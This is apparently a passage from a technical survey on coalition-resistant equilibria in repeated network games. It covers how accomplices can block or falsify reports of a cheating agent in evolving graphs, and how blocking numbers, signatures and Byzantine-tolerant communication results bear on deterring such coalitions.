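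Laraki also proves that such an equilibrium exists under three conditions. Each agent's strategies must form a compact convex set, roughly a closed and bounded set without gaps or dents. Payoffs must vary continuously with the strategies. Finally, for any agreement and any set of deviations by permitted coalitions that each raise every member's payoff by at least some fixed amount, the agreement must not be an average of the deviations' outcomes, or a limit of such averages. When only single agents may deviate, this third condition reduces to a standard condition for Nash equilibrium.

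Benso (2025) studies lone deviators in *A Folk Theorem for Indefinitely Repeated Network Games*, but suggests Laraki's definition for coalitions in networks. The permitted coalitions would be the sets of neighbours of each agent. Benso leaves open whether this is the right choice. In an evolving graph, the list of permitted coalitions would have to change from round to round, and it would leave out accomplices who know each other but are never neighbours of the same agent.

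### A game on which the definitions disagree

*Coalitions and Mediators in Multiagent Games* reproduces a three-player game from Bernheim and colleagues. Agents 1 and 2 each choose A or B, and agent 3 chooses X or Y. The table gives the payoffs of agents 1, 2 and 3, in that order.

| | Agent 3 chooses X | Agent 3 chooses Y |
|---|---|---|
| **Agents 1 and 2 both choose A** | 1, 1, −5 | −1, −1, 5 |
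| **Agents 1 and 2 both choose B** | 0, 0, 10 | −2, −2, 0 |
| **Agents 1 and 2 choose differently** | −5, −5, 0 | −5, −5, 0 |

Each outcome's name lists the agents' choices in order. AAY and BBX are both Nash equilibria, since any agent who deviates alone from either one does worse.

BBX gives agent 3 its best payoff. But agents 1 and 2 can switch to A together and get 1 each instead of 0, and neither would then want to switch back alone. BBX therefore withstands every coalition except agents 1 and 2 acting as a pair, so it is stable if those two can coordinate only in a coalition that includes agent 3.

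AAY is 2-strong, because agents 1 and 2 cannot do better than −1 while agent 3 plays Y, and agent 3 cannot get more than 5 by deviating with only one of them. It is not 2-resilient, because agent 3 could switch to X, which would raise agent 1's payoff from −1 to 1 and lower agent 3's by ten. It is also not strong, because all three agents would gain by moving to BBX. AAY is still coalition-proof, because the move to BBX is not self-enforcing. After that move, agents 1 and 2 would both switch back to A.

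| | AAY | BBX |
|---|---|---|
| Nash equilibrium | yes | yes |
| 2-strong | yes | no |
| 2-resilient | no | no |
| Strong | no | no |
| Coalition-proof | yes | no |
| Withstands all coalitions except agents 1 and 2 as a pair | no | yes |

The game has no strong equilibrium, even if agents can randomise. In its only other Nash equilibrium, agents 1 and 2 each choose A with probability 5/11 and agent 3 plays X. Agents 1 and 2 would again do better by both choosing A.

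Some of the definitions imply others. A k-resilient equilibrium is k-strong, because if no member of a coalition can gain, not all of them can. A strong equilibrium is semi-strong, and a semi-strong equilibrium is coalition-proof, because each definition has fewer deviations to rule out than the one before. But a k-strong equilibrium need not be coalition-proof when k is smaller than the number of agents. Suppose two agents get 1 each if both go left, 2 each if both go right, and nothing otherwise. Both going left is a Nash equilibrium, and hence 1-strong, but it is not coalition-proof, because going right together is a self-enforcing improvement.

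Coalition-proof equilibria can also fail to exist. In an example from Moreno and Wooders, three agents each choose heads or tails. If all three match, agents 1 and 2 win 1 each and agent 3 loses 2. Otherwise, agents 1 and 2 lose 1 each and agent 3 wins 2. Agents 1 and 2 can improve on every Nash equilibrium by coordinating, and neither then gains by deviating from their plan. The game does have a stable agreement if agents 1 and 2 can toss a coin that agent 3 does not see. Agents 1 and 2 both follow the coin, and agent 3 chooses at random. All three then get 0 on average, and no coalition can do better. But Liu, Farina and Ozdaglar (2026), in *Computing Equilibrium beyond Unilateral Deviation*, prove that some three-player games have no coalition-proof equilibrium even with shared randomness.

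For a network, this means proving for each protocol that it withstands coalitions. Abraham, Dolev and Halpern (2018), in *Distributed Protocols for Leader Election*, construct such protocols for agents who must agree on a leader from among themselves. In a network where every agent can message every other, they obtain a fair protocol that withstands coalitions of fewer than half the agents.

### Payments between members

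If coalition members can pay one another, only their total gain matters, because they can divide it so that everyone benefits. Game theorists call this transferable utility. An agreement withstands a coalition C with payments if, for every plan τ,

Σ [uᵢ(τ, σ) − uᵢ(σ)] ≤ 0,

where the sum runs over the members of C. This test is stricter than k-strong equilibrium and more lenient than k-resilience.

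The middle position makes sense for exchanges. In the deviation that ruled out 2-resilience, one agent withholds from a willing partner. The agent saves 1 and the partner loses β. With β at 4 and no cost of receiving, the pair loses 3 in total, so no payment between them could make both better off. If the cover-up by agents 1 and 4 prevents all punishment, it gains them 1 in total, so it counts as a profitable deviation when payments are allowed. Without payments, agent 4 gains nothing by dropping the report, so the cover-up alone does not violate 2-strong equilibrium.

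But accomplices who meet in the network can reward each other without money. Suppose agent 4 drops the report and, at a meeting with agent 1, withholds its own value with probability 1/10. Agent 4 saves 0.1 on average. Agent 1 loses 0.4 on average, does not complain, and still keeps 0.6 of what it saved by cheating agent 2, before discounting. Both members are better off, so the cover-up also violates 2-strong equilibrium. Ruling out payments in money therefore protects the agreement only against accomplices who never meet in the network or who have no other way to reward each other.

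### Shared information and private talk

Members of a coalition may also know more together than any of them knows alone. The 2007 definitions of Abraham and colleagues let members pool their private information when they choose a plan. In an exchange network, that information includes who has already heard an accusation. If agent 4 tells agent 1 which neighbours have heard it, agent 1 knows whom it still has to deceive. Pooling knowledge of future links matters less, because Vilaça and Rodrigues already require each agent's strategy to be a best reply on every permitted evolving graph, as if the agent knew the graph. A coalition version could impose the same requirement on joint plans.

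Whether an agreement withstands coalitions also depends on when they form their plans. In Moreno and Wooders's model, a mediator privately recommends an action to each agent, and coalitions plan before the recommendations arrive. In Einy and Peleg's model, coalitions plan afterwards. The two models can give different results even when there are only two agents. In a network, agent 1 might recruit agent 4 before cheating, or only when the report is already on its way. To deter coalitions that form after the cheating, a protocol must withstand joint deviations after every history, including those in which someone has already cheated.

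Coalition members have still more options if they can talk during the game. In an example from the 2007 paper, agent 1 privately learns a random bit, and agents 3 and 4 can each guess it or pass. They get 5 for a right guess, -5 for a wrong one, and 1 for passing. Agent 2 also has a bit, which determines whether agents 1 and 2 get agent 3's payoff or agent 4's. Without talk, guessing would average 0, so agents 3 and 4 both pass. If agent 1 can send agent 3 one message, agent 1 reveals the bit, agent 3 guesses right and gets 5, and agents 1 and 2 also do better on average. Abraham and colleagues therefore give the coalition private channels in their final definition.

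Such channels would matter a great deal in Vilaça and Rodrigues's model, where news travels only along journeys. Suppose agent 4 meets agent 3 the round after agent 1 cheats agent 2, before news of the breach could have reached agent 4 through the network. If agent 1 can phone agent 4, agent 4 can use that meeting to prepare agent 3 with a false story about agent 2. The coalition then acts like a single agent present at several places in the network. Without a phone, its members can coordinate only through plans made in advance and messages sent over the network's own links.

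Private channels, pooled information and payments can only add to the deviations a coalition finds worthwhile, so a protocol that withstands a coalition with all three also withstands the same coalition without them. A designer who does not know how the members communicate is therefore safest assuming that they have all three. The private gifts that make 2-resilience impossible do not defeat a protocol designed on this assumption.

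### Finding and checking such agreements

Nobody knows an efficient general method for finding strong equilibria, and Liu and colleagues survey the results on how hard the problem is. Finding a strong equilibrium is at least as hard as finding a Nash equilibrium, which also has no known efficient algorithm. Even deciding whether one exists is NP-complete for symmetric two-player games, so an efficient method would also solve a vast range of other problems believed to be hard. With three players, it is as hard as deciding whether a system of polynomial equations and inequalities has a real solution.

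The problem is easier when payoffs are concave in the joint strategies of any group of agents, meaning that a mix of two joint plans gives a payoff at least as high as the average of the two plans' payoffs. Under this assumption, *The Computational Complexity of Variational Inequalities and Applications in Game Theory* (Kapron and Samieefar, 2024) shows that, for coalitions up to a fixed size, finding an approximate k-strong, k-resilient or coalition-proof equilibrium is about as hard as finding an approximate Nash equilibrium.

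When no agreement withstands every coalition, Liu and colleagues propose choosing the agreement that minimises the largest average gain per member that any coalition can achieve by deviating. Such an agreement always exists if the agents can follow a shared random signal. In the single exchange with β at 4, always sending lets one agent gain 1 by withholding, and always withholding lets the pair gain 3 each by switching to sending. If the agents follow a shared signal, so that both send with probability 3/4 and both withhold otherwise, neither a lone agent nor the pair can gain more than 0.75 per member.

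Finding this compromise is NP-hard in general, but Liu and colleagues' algorithm is fast when the pattern of who affects whose payoff is close to a tree.

Coalitions also make it harder to check a given protocol. With 100 agents there are 166,750 coalitions of at most three members, each with infinitely many plans. For lone deviators, Vilaça and Rodrigues could use the one-shot deviation principle and check only single departures from the protocol, but this doesn't work for k-strong equilibrium. Suppose the culprit gains 3 from a cover-up and the accomplice loses 1. If agents 1 and 4 take turns cheating and covering up, each gains 2 overall, ignoring discounting. But each step on its own leaves one of them worse off, so checking single steps would find no deviation that benefits both.

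Payments between members remove this difficulty, because the first cover-up alone raises the pair's total by 2. If members can pay one another, share everything they know at every moment and discount the future equally, the coalition has one objective and one body of information, so the one-shot deviation principle applies to it as it does to a lone agent.

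## How accomplices can stop a report from reaching a punisher

A lone deviator can block only the reports that would pass through it, but accomplices can block reports on routes that avoid it. Suppose first that accomplices cannot lie. The victim of a breach signs its report, nobody can forge or alter the report, and nobody signs a false one. An accomplice can still withhold a report or decline to punish. Suppose also that agents report only breaches, so an agent who receives no report carries on as if no breach had occurred. Vilaça and Rodrigues's protocol for valuable exchanges treats missing reports this way.

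### Silence and pardon

In the example with four agents, agent 4 can protect agent 1 by dropping the report on its way to agent 3, even though the network satisfies timely punishments.

The accomplice can also be the last agent on the report's route. Suppose agent 4 is honest and passes the report on, but agent 3 is the accomplice and no other informed agent will meet agent 1 soon. Agent 3 can pardon agent 1 by not asking for the penance. Only these two see what they send each other, so nobody else learns of the pardon. Agent 3 loses nothing by pardoning, since a penance lowers agent 1's payoff by π without raising anyone else's.

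One of Vilaça and Rodrigues's proofs about agents who act alone uses a "lenient evasive strategy", in which an agent ignores a neighbour's defection and hides it from everyone it meets later. The agent gains because the protocol would otherwise require it to send a value that it would rather withhold. If the culprit shares the proceeds, an accomplice has a reason to hide the defection even without that benefit.

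### A network with six agents

Agent i cheats agent j in round 1. The agents then meet as follows.

| Round | Meetings |
|---|---|
| 2 | j with a, j with b |
| 3 | a with l, b with l, b with p |
| 4 | l with i, p with i |

The report can take three routes back to the culprit:

- j → a → l → i
- j → b → l → i
- j → b → p → i

No single accomplice can block all three routes to a punisher. If agent a keeps quiet, agent b still informs both l and p. If agent b keeps quiet, agent a still informs l. If agent l pardons the culprit, agent p can punish it, and if p pardons it, l can. Two accomplices can do more, depending on which two they are.

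| Accomplices | Route they leave open |
|---|---|
| a and b | none, since both drop the report |
| l and p | none, since both pardon |
| b and l | none, since b drops the report and l pardons |
| a and l | j → b → p → i |
| a and p | j → b → l → i |
| b and p | j → a → l → i |

Agent i therefore needs two well-placed accomplices. The network protects agent j against any coalition of two, including the deviator, but not against every coalition of three.

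If j and i also meet in round 5, no coalition without j can block the punishment, because j remembers what happened to it without needing a relay. A coalition that includes j has no reason to commit the breach and hide it, because the breach only lowers its members' total.

### The condition for coalitions

Vilaça and Rodrigues do not write out the condition that their conjecture requires. The version below is derived from their definitions and is not a published theorem.

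A coalition of k agents consists of the deviator and k − 1 accomplices. The condition is that there is a number ρ such that, for

- every permitted evolving graph,
- every two agents i and j who meet in a round m, and
- every set A of at most k − 1 agents that contains neither i nor j,

some journey leads from j to i between rounds m + 1 and m + ρ − 1 without passing through A.

The journey ends at the culprit, agent i, so that the last agent before i is the punisher. A journey that avoids A therefore has honest relays and an honest punisher. An accomplice who stays silent and one who pardons i are treated the same way, as an agent missing from a route. Journeys visit each agent at most once, so agent i cannot relay a report about itself. When k = 1, the set A is empty and the condition is the same as timely punishments.

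For a given meeting and ρ, let the blocking number be the size of the smallest set of other agents that includes at least one agent from every such journey. The condition is then that the blocking number is at least k for every meeting. In the six-agent example, it is 2. If the victim meets the culprit again in time, no set of other agents can stop the report, so the blocking number is infinite.

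The same quantity appears in research on unreliable networks. *Reliable Communication in a Dynamic Network in the Presence of Byzantine Faults* (Maurer, Tixeuil and Defago, 2014) considers networks in which up to f of the nodes between a sender and a recipient are Byzantine, meaning that they may behave in any way. It shows that if nodes can sign messages, the sender can reach the recipient exactly when the blocking number between the two is greater than f. If f nodes can cover every route, they can drop every copy of the message; otherwise at least one route of honest nodes remains, and the signature shows the recipient that the message is genuine. Setting f = k − 1 and letting agent i be the recipient gives the condition above, apart from the deadline ρ.

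The condition requires an open route for each possible coalition, and the route may differ from one coalition to another. Requiring a single route that is safe from all coalitions would be far more demanding. When k is 2 or more, any relay might be an accomplice, so the only such route would be a second meeting between victim and culprit.

A designer who knows something about likely accomplices can impose a weaker condition. With Laraki's idea of listing the coalitions that can form, the set A need only range over the groups on the list. Suppose that in the six-agent example one company owns agents a and l, another owns b and p, and agent i can recruit only one company. Whichever company it recruits, a report can still travel along the other company's route, so agent i cannot escape punishment even with two accomplices.

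### When the condition is enough

Consider the protocol for valuable exchanges with signed accusations, and suppose coalition members can pay one another. A coalition of at most k agents adopts a plan while everyone is still cooperating. The members can't raise their total payoff by changing how they treat one another, because an honest exchange already gives two neighbours the largest possible joint payoff, so they can gain only by cheating outsiders.

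A member who cheats outsiders in some round has fewer than n victims, so it saves less than n. By the condition, a victim's report reaches an outsider who meets this member less than ρ rounds later and demands a penance. Seen from the round of the breach, the penance costs at least δ^ρ·π. As with a lone deviator, refusing the penance would cost the member even more. So the coalition's total cannot rise if

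δ^ρ·π ≥ n.

This is the inequality for a lone deviator, and it does not become harder to satisfy merely because more members cheat, since each culprit owes its own penances. But accomplices can block the fast routes, so a larger coalition usually means a larger ρ. With ten agents, π = 20 and no cost of receiving, a ρ of 4 requires δ to be at least about 0.84 and β to exceed 81. If accomplices can delay the report so that ρ has to be 7, δ must be at least about 0.91 and β must exceed 141.

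A plan that makes every member better off also raises their total payoff, so the condition is sufficient for k-strong equilibrium too, under the same assumptions about β and δ.

This condition does not guarantee k-resilience, and no condition on the network could, because one member can always make another a private gift of the kind described in the previous section. If such gifts are ignored, the condition is sufficient. No member can then gain from cheating outsiders, because each is punished for its own breaches, whatever happens to the others.

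The discussion so far covers plans that begin while everyone is cooperating. Vilaça and Rodrigues also test a lone agent's strategy after every other history. No protocol in their model can pass the same test when it is applied to pairs who can pay each other. To deter agent i, a protocol must make i worse off in some meeting after a breach. In that meeting, i and its neighbour get less in total than they would from an honest exchange. They can instead exchange honestly in secret, act afterwards as if the punishment had happened, and share the difference.

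This refutes one strong reading of the conjecture. Members gain by pardoning one another after a breach, but if the network satisfies the condition, some outsider still collects a penance large enough to make the breach unprofitable, even if members expect the pardons.

### When a network can do without it

Vilaça and Rodrigues's proof that timely punishments are necessary carries over only partly to coalitions. If the condition fails for every ρ, then for any ρ there is a meeting after which k − 1 accomplices can block every route to a punisher for a period of length ρ. Agent i cheats at that meeting, and the coalition acts toward everyone who has not heard the news as if i had cooperated. The people i meets during this period do not know that i cheated, so i's payoff from them does not fall.

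After that, the others can reduce each member's payoff by at most yn per round, where y is again the largest difference a single interaction can make, so the coalition's total loss is at most k·δ^ρ·yn/(1 − δ). In the earlier example with ten agents, β = 4 and δ = 0.9, a lone deviator gained from any breach that stayed hidden for 59 rounds. A coalition of three gains from any breach that stays hidden for 70 rounds.

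But this calculation assumes that nobody punishes the accomplices in the meantime, and a protocol could have other agents punish them. An accomplice can suppress a report only after receiving it. On any route from victim to culprit, the first coalition member to receive the report gets it from an outsider, who could punish that member immediately. In the six-agent example, agent j meets both a and b in round 2. Suppose j withholds its value from each of them, and they withhold theirs in return. With β at 4 and δ at 0.9, a and b lose 3 each, or 5.4 together when discounted to round 1, while agent i saved only 1. The coalition of i, a and b therefore loses overall, even though a and b stop the report.

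Such a protocol punishes bystanders, since agents a and b pay even if agent i acted alone. An innocent agent who will pay each time it meets someone informed also has its own reason to drop the report, because it benefits when fewer agents are informed. A designer might try charging each agent once, when it first hears of a breach, so that passing the news on adds no further charge. It is an open question whether this can be made an equilibrium. If it can, timely punishments alone would expose every coalition to some penalty. With payments, the argument for necessity therefore covers only protocols that punish nobody but the accused.

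For k-resilience, somebody has to punish agent i itself, because agent i's own gain is enough to break the agreement, however much the accomplices suffer.

The argument also relies on agent l hearing nothing when everyone behaves well, so that a blocked report goes unnoticed. If instead everyone knew the evolving graph, and both victims and satisfied partners signed a statement after each exchange, agent l would expect to hear from agent j by the end of round 3. Agents a and b cannot forge a statement that i behaved well, so if they passed nothing on, agent l would know that something was wrong, though not who was to blame.

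Under k-strong equilibrium without payments, the condition is stricter than necessary, because an accomplice who only keeps quiet gains nothing by it. In a network of seven agents, agent i trades with l and p in every round, and agent j trades with u and v. Agent a trades with l, p, u and v in every round. Agents i and j meet once, in round 1, and after that a is the only link between the two groups.

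If i cheats j, the report has to pass through agent a, so the blocking number is 1 and the condition fails for k = 2. Yet the protocol for valuable exchanges is 2-strong here if β and δ are high enough. Agent a never meets i, so i cannot reward it. Agent a also cannot profit by cheating its own partners, because each of them will meet it again in the next round. Agent a therefore gains nothing from the silence that would benefit i. If i could send money to a, the two could split the gain, and the protocol would fail.

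More generally, a coalition cannot break a k-strong agreement if one of its members never meets the others and cannot cheat outsiders without being punished. Punishing that member alone is then enough.

Pardons leave less room for this exception, because an agent must meet the culprit to pardon it and can collect a non-monetary reward when they meet. In the six-agent example, agents l and p can each pardon agent i and, as a reward, withhold their own value with probability 1/10. If β is 4, agent i loses at most 0.8 of expected value and keeps at least 0.2 of what it saved, while l and p each save 0.1, so all three gain. A silent relay such as agent a in the two groups may have no such opportunity.

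The table collects these results for k ≥ 2. The sufficiency results assume that exchanges are valuable and agents are patient. The necessity results assume that when no report arrives, it looks as if no one has deviated.

| Test the agreement must pass | Is the condition sufficient? | Is it necessary? |
|---|---|---|
| No coalition gains in total, starting from cooperation | yes | only if the protocol punishes nobody but the accused |
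| No coalition gains in total after any history | no, and no protocol passes | does not arise |
| k-strong, without payments | yes | no |
| k-resilient | no, and no protocol passes | does not arise |
| k-resilient, leaving aside gifts between members | yes | yes |

### Why counting separate routes is not enough

If a report can take k routes that share no relays, k − 1 accomplices cannot block them all. In a network whose links never change, the converse is also true for two agents who are not neighbours. By Menger's theorem, the largest number of such routes between them equals the smallest number of other agents whose removal disconnects them.

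The theorem fails in evolving graphs. Berman proved this in the 1990s, and Kempe, Kleinberg and Kumar gave an example, which *Temporal Network Optimization Subject to Connectivity Constraints* (2015) reproduces, with no two separate routes and yet no single node that blocks them all. Maurer and colleagues give a small example with three relays, in which a message can cross several links in one time step. The same routes are possible with one link per round. Agent i cheats agent j in round 1, and the later meetings are these:

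| Round | Meetings |
|---|---|
| 2 | j with a |
| 3 | a with c |
| 4 | c with i |
| 5 | j with c |
| 6 | a with b, c with b |
| 7 | b with i |

The report can travel j → a → c → i by round 4, or j → a → b → i or j → c → b → i by round 7. A longer route passes through all three relays. Any two of these routes share a relay, so the number of separate routes is 1. But if only one relay is an accomplice, some route still avoids it, so the blocking number is 2.

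If the same links were always present, there would be two separate paths, j → c → i and j → a → b → i. The short path fails because agent c meets i in round 4, before it meets j in round 5. Agent c can punish i in time only if it hears from agent a.

Counting separate routes is therefore a safe test but too strict, because it would reject this network for coalitions of two even though no single accomplice can keep the report from an honest punisher.

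The accomplice can still delay the punishment. If agent c is honest, i can lose a value in round 4, three rounds after the breach. If c is the accomplice, the punishment has to wait for agent b in round 7. With β at 4 and δ at 0.75, the discounted loss of one value is 1.69 after three rounds but only 0.71 after six. Since i saved 1 by cheating, the delay makes cheating profitable even though c doesn't block every route. The blocking number therefore has to be calculated for a particular deadline: it is 1 if the punishment must come by round 4, and 2 if it may come as late as round 7.

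*An Introduction to Temporal Graphs* (2015) describes two versions of Menger's theorem that hold in evolving graphs, but neither fits accomplices, who are disloyal in every round. One version is for links instead of nodes. The other is for "departure times", where one removes a node's outgoing links in a single time step. Suppose j meets a in rounds 2 and 4, and a meets i in rounds 3 and 5. The two journeys from j to i never leave the same agent in the same round, so they count as separate in the version with departure times, even though agent a can block both.

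*Finding Structure in Dynamic Networks* (2018) notes that the original theorem still holds when the links that ever appear form a suitable kind of graph. The largest number of separate routes then equals the size of the smallest blocking set, regardless of when each link appears. A designer who controls which agents can ever meet, but not when, could aim for such a graph.

### Checking a network

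It is easy to check whether a deviator with one accomplice can stop a report in a given evolving graph. For each meeting, the check removes each of the other agents in turn and tests whether the report still gets from victim to culprit before the deadline. With 100 agents, that takes 98 tests per meeting. Finding separate routes from victim to culprit is much harder. *On Temporal Graph Exploration* (2015) reports that Kempe, Kleinberg and Kumar proved it NP-complete to decide whether even two exist. For small coalitions, removing agents is therefore both the more exact test and the easier one.

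Larger coalitions are harder to check by trying every set of accomplices. For each meeting among 100 agents, there are 4,753 possible pairs of accomplices and about 14 trillion possible sets of ten. *The Complexity of Finding Small Separators in Temporal Graphs* (Zschoche, Fluschnik and colleagues, 2017) shows that whether a faster general method is available depends on the deadline. If the network lasts at most four rounds and a message crosses at most one link per round, as it does here, an efficient algorithm can determine whether a given number of nodes is enough to block all journeys. From five rounds on, the problem is NP-complete. So there is a fast check if every punishment must come within four rounds of the breach, but no known check is fast in all cases if the deadline is later.

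Zschoche and colleagues' algorithm adapts a theorem about short paths in unchanging graphs. For paths of at most four links, the greatest number of separate paths again equals the size of the smallest blocking set. To apply this to an evolving graph, they build a graph with fixed, directed links that has the same blocking sets. They also show that longer deadlines are manageable if all the links that ever appear can be drawn without crossings on a flat surface. For any fixed number of rounds, the running time then grows only slightly faster than the number of meetings.

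These methods check one evolving graph at a time, but in Vilaça and Rodrigues's model the condition must hold on every graph the adversary may choose, and there may be infinitely many. A designer then needs a simpler property that all these graphs share and that implies the condition.

Bonomi, Farina and Tixeuil (2025) supply two candidate properties in *On the Solvability of Byzantine-tolerant Reliable Communication in Dynamic Networks*, which extends Maurer and colleagues' result to messages between any two nodes, sent at any time. One property is that each round's graph is k-connected, meaning that it stays connected after the removal of any k − 1 nodes. With the accomplices removed, at least one informed agent still meets an uninformed one in every round, so the report reaches every remaining agent, including the culprit, within n − k rounds. With ten agents and coalitions of up to three,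 that is seven rounds. At δ = 0.9, the threat of losing one value then deters a breach if β is at least about 2.1.

The other property allows the network to be disconnected in some rounds. It requires that some set of links forms a k-connected graph and that each of these links keeps reappearing. This is enough for Bonomi and colleagues, who require only that a message arrive eventually. A punishment has a deadline, and a report could miss it even if every link keeps reappearing, so here each link must reappear within a fixed number of rounds, B. The report then takes at most B(n − k) rounds. If B is 5 in the example with ten agents, that is 35 rounds, and β has to be about 40 for the loss of one value to deter a breach.

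Bonomi and colleagues' work is the closest recent result to Vilaça and Rodrigues's conjecture, but it does not settle the conjecture because their faulty nodes have no payoffs and their honest nodes are assumed to follow the protocol. No proof or refutation that accounts for incentives seems to have appeared by late 2026.

Maurer and colleagues used records of encounters between participants carrying small wireless devices at the Infocom 2005 conference. For the ten participants with the most contacts, they examined which pairs could communicate within ten minutes if one of the ten might be compromised. At 9:15 in the morning, 60% of pairs met directly, and all pairs could communicate using signed messages and relays. If we treat each pair as a victim and a culprit, every pair at that moment had a blocking number of at least 2, so one accomplice could not have stopped a report.

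The figure varied over the day, peaking around arrivals and breaks, and it comes from the most sociable people at a conference. The same authors also simulated ten robots moving at random on a grid and ten travellers in the Paris metro. With one compromised node, signed messages sent through relays arrived in about half the average time the two parties took to meet. A short average time is not enough for deterrence, because robots that move at random can stay apart for any length of time. No ρ therefore covers every path they might take, and a culprit who knew the paths in advance could pick a victim whose report would arrive too late.

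## Identifying the culprits when accomplices can lie

Suppose agent 2 tells agent 3 that agent 1 took its file and sent nothing back. Agent 1 says it did send something, and nobody else saw the exchange, so agent 3 can't tell who is lying. The previous section avoided this problem by assuming that agents sign their reports and never sign false ones. If agents can lie, accomplices can contradict true reports and invent false ones. If reports are also unsigned, accomplices can alter the ones they pass on.

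### What a signature proves

A digital signature lets anyone check who wrote a message and whether anyone has changed it since. If agent 2 signs its accusation, agent 4 can't change it to accuse somebody else. But agent 2 can still sign a false accusation.

Signing the files doesn't help either. If agent 1 signs each file it sends, agent 2 can prove that a file arrived, but it has no reason to do so if it wants to accuse agent 1. Nobody else can tell whether agent 2 hid the file or never received it. Requiring receipts leaves the same problem, because agent 2 can take the file and refuse to sign for it. Agent 1 then complains about a missing receipt, while agent 2 claims that no file arrived.

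### Believing every accusation

Vilaça and Rodrigues's protocol for valuable exchanges works without identifying liars. Since no message can cancel an accusation, a coalition can protect a guilty member only by keeping the accusation from reaching anyone who would act on it. The coalition also gains nothing by accusing outsiders, because penances benefit nobody. So if exchanges are valuable and agents are patient enough, the previous section's condition on the blocking number still makes the protocol k-strong when accomplices can lie, even without signatures.

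False accusations harm innocent agents. With four agents, ρ = 4, π = 5, β = 22 and no cost of receiving, an honest exchange is worth 21 to each side. If a liar spreads one false accusation against agent 3 for each of the last four rounds, agent 3 owes 20 in penances at every exchange and is left with 1. The liar loses nothing by doing this. False accusations also weaken deterrence. The protocol records at most one offence per agent per round, so an agent that expects to be accused whatever it does loses nothing more by cheating.

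k-strong equilibrium ignores such harm, since it asks only whether the coalition gains. Immunity, the requirement that a few agents cannot hurt the rest, rules it out.

In other schemes, liars can profit. Fudenberg and Maskin's scheme gives punishers a bonus once the penalty is over, and Benso points out that an agent might falsely accuse a neighbour to collect it. A scheme with such rewards therefore has to establish who did what.

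### Witnesses who share a neighbour

A breach is easier to prove if several agents notice it. Laclau (2012), in *Communication in Repeated Network Games with Imperfect Monitoring*, studies a fixed network in which each agent's payoff depends on its own action and those of its neighbours. Agents see only their own payoffs, but they can send messages to everybody, including public announcements. Laclau assumes that whenever one agent deviates, the payoff of each of its neighbours changes. The neighbours then know that someone has deviated, but not which of their own neighbours did.

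Laclau proves that the folk theorem holds in this setting exactly when no two agents have the same neighbours, not counting each other. Under this condition, if agent i suspects j or k, some agent is a neighbour of only one of them, and i can identify the deviator from whether that agent noticed anything.

If j and k have the same neighbours, no such witness exists. In Laclau's example (omitting some very small terms), agent i favours either j or k in each round. The favoured agent gets 2 if it cooperates and 6 if it defects, while the other gets 0. Agent i gets 1 if j and k act alike and 0 otherwise. Under the agreement, j and k always cooperate and i favours each half the time, so all three average 1.

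Suppose j tosses a coin in each round to decide whether to cooperate, and sends the messages it would send if k were tossing the coin. Agent i's payoff then varies between 0 and 1 exactly as it would if k were guilty. Agent i can punish j only by favouring k, and k only by favouring j. A coin-tosser averages 4 when favoured. If i responds by favouring j in a share s of the rounds, j can get 4s by deviating and k can get 4(1 − s). These sum to 4, so at least one of them can get 2 or more, which is more than the 1 it would get under the agreement.

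Agents j and k can do still better together. If both always defect, they average 3 each, while i still gets 1 and so notices nothing. Laclau's assumption about payoffs covers only one deviator at a time, and here the two deviations cancel out in i's payoff.

### How two colluders frame an innocent agent

When no two agents have the same neighbours, Laclau identifies the deviator by having every agent publicly list, in each round, the agents it considers innocent. An agent normally lists itself and its neighbours. If its payoff has changed, it lists everyone except its neighbours, and if it has deviated, it is supposed to confess by listing everyone but itself. Appearing on two lists is enough to clear an agent. A single lying witness cannot hide the deviation, because the deviator still confesses.

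Five agents in a circle satisfy Laclau's condition. The table gives their lists in two situations.

| Announced by | Nothing has happened | Agent 3 has cheated and denies it |
|---|---|---|
| Agent 1 | 5, 1, 2 | 5, 1, 2 |
| Agent 2 | 1, 2, 3 | 2, 4, 5 |
| Agent 3 | 2, 3, 4 | 2, 3, 4 |
| Agent 4 | 3, 4, 5 | 1, 2, 4 |
| Agent 5 | 4, 5, 1 | 4, 5, 1 |

In the right-hand column only agent 3 vouches for agent 3, so the others punish it. But even if agent 3 is innocent, agents 2 and 4 can produce the same column by announcing the lists shown there. Agents 1 and 5 then see the same lists as they would if agent 3 were guilty, so they can't distinguish the two cases by any way of counting the lists.

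Two colluders can also hide a real breach. Suppose agent 3 cheats and denies it, with agent 1 as its accomplice. Agent 1 isn't affected by the breach but announces 1, 3 and 4, as if one of its own neighbours had cheated. Every agent now appears on two lists, so the non-colluding agents punish nobody.

Suppose all of an agent's neighbours see exactly what it does, and a coalition has at most k members. If the agent is guilty, up to k − 1 neighbours may be accomplices who deny it. If it is innocent, up to k neighbours may accuse it falsely. With 2k − 1 neighbours, k accusations and k − 1 denials are therefore consistent with either guilt or innocence. With 2k neighbours, a guilty agent faces at least k + 1 accusations and an innocent one at most k, so the others can convict an agent when at least k + 1 neighbours accuse it. This count is not a published theorem, but it accounts for the cases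 so far. Two witnesses are needed against a lone liar, and a private exchange has only one, the victim. The circle provides two, which is enough against one liar but not against two colluders.

Adding links provides more witnesses but can break Laclau's condition. If all five agents are neighbours, each has four witnesses, but they all have the same neighbours, so an agent that sees only its own payoff suspects everyone.

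### How many routes a report needs

The agents in Laclau's model can address everybody at once, but in most networks a punisher far from the witnesses has to rely on relays, who can lie about what the witnesses told them.

In the six-agent example of the previous section, agent l hears about agent i's conduct from both a and b. Suppose reports are unsigned, and a passes on an accusation while b passes on a message that all went well. Then a can frame i if l acts on a single accusation, but b can protect i if l waits for two. A third independent relay would break the tie.

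Danny Dolev proved in 1982 that if up to f agents in a fixed network may behave arbitrarily, the others can communicate reliably only if the network is (2f + 1)-connected, meaning that any two agents who are not neighbours have at least 2f + 1 routes between them that share no relay. *Practical Byzantine Reliable Broadcast on Partially Connected Networks (Extended version)* (2021) describes Dolev's rule that the receiver accepts a message once it has arrived by f + 1 separate routes. The f liars can corrupt at most f of these copies, so at least one is genuine. With 2f + 1 routes, at least f + 1 genuine copies always arrive. With only 2f routes, f copies may contradict the other f, and the receiver cannot tell which are false.

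If senders sign their messages, relays can only drop them, and f + 1 separate routes are enough. In evolving graphs, the blocking number replaces the number of separate routes, and the previous section gave the threshold for signed messages. Bonomi and colleagues also give the threshold for unsigned messages.

| What relays can do | Separate routes needed in a fixed network | Blocking number needed in an evolving graph |
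|---|---|---|
| Alter or invent messages | 2f + 1 | more than 2f |
| Only drop messages, for instance because senders sign them | f + 1 | more than f |

Signatures make a large difference in small networks. Bonomi and colleagues show that when up to f agents may lie, any two honest agents can always communicate if every round's graph is (2f + 1)-connected. If three of ten agents may lie, the graph must be 7-connected to meet this condition, so each agent must meet at least seven of the nine others in every round. Signatures reduce this minimum to four.

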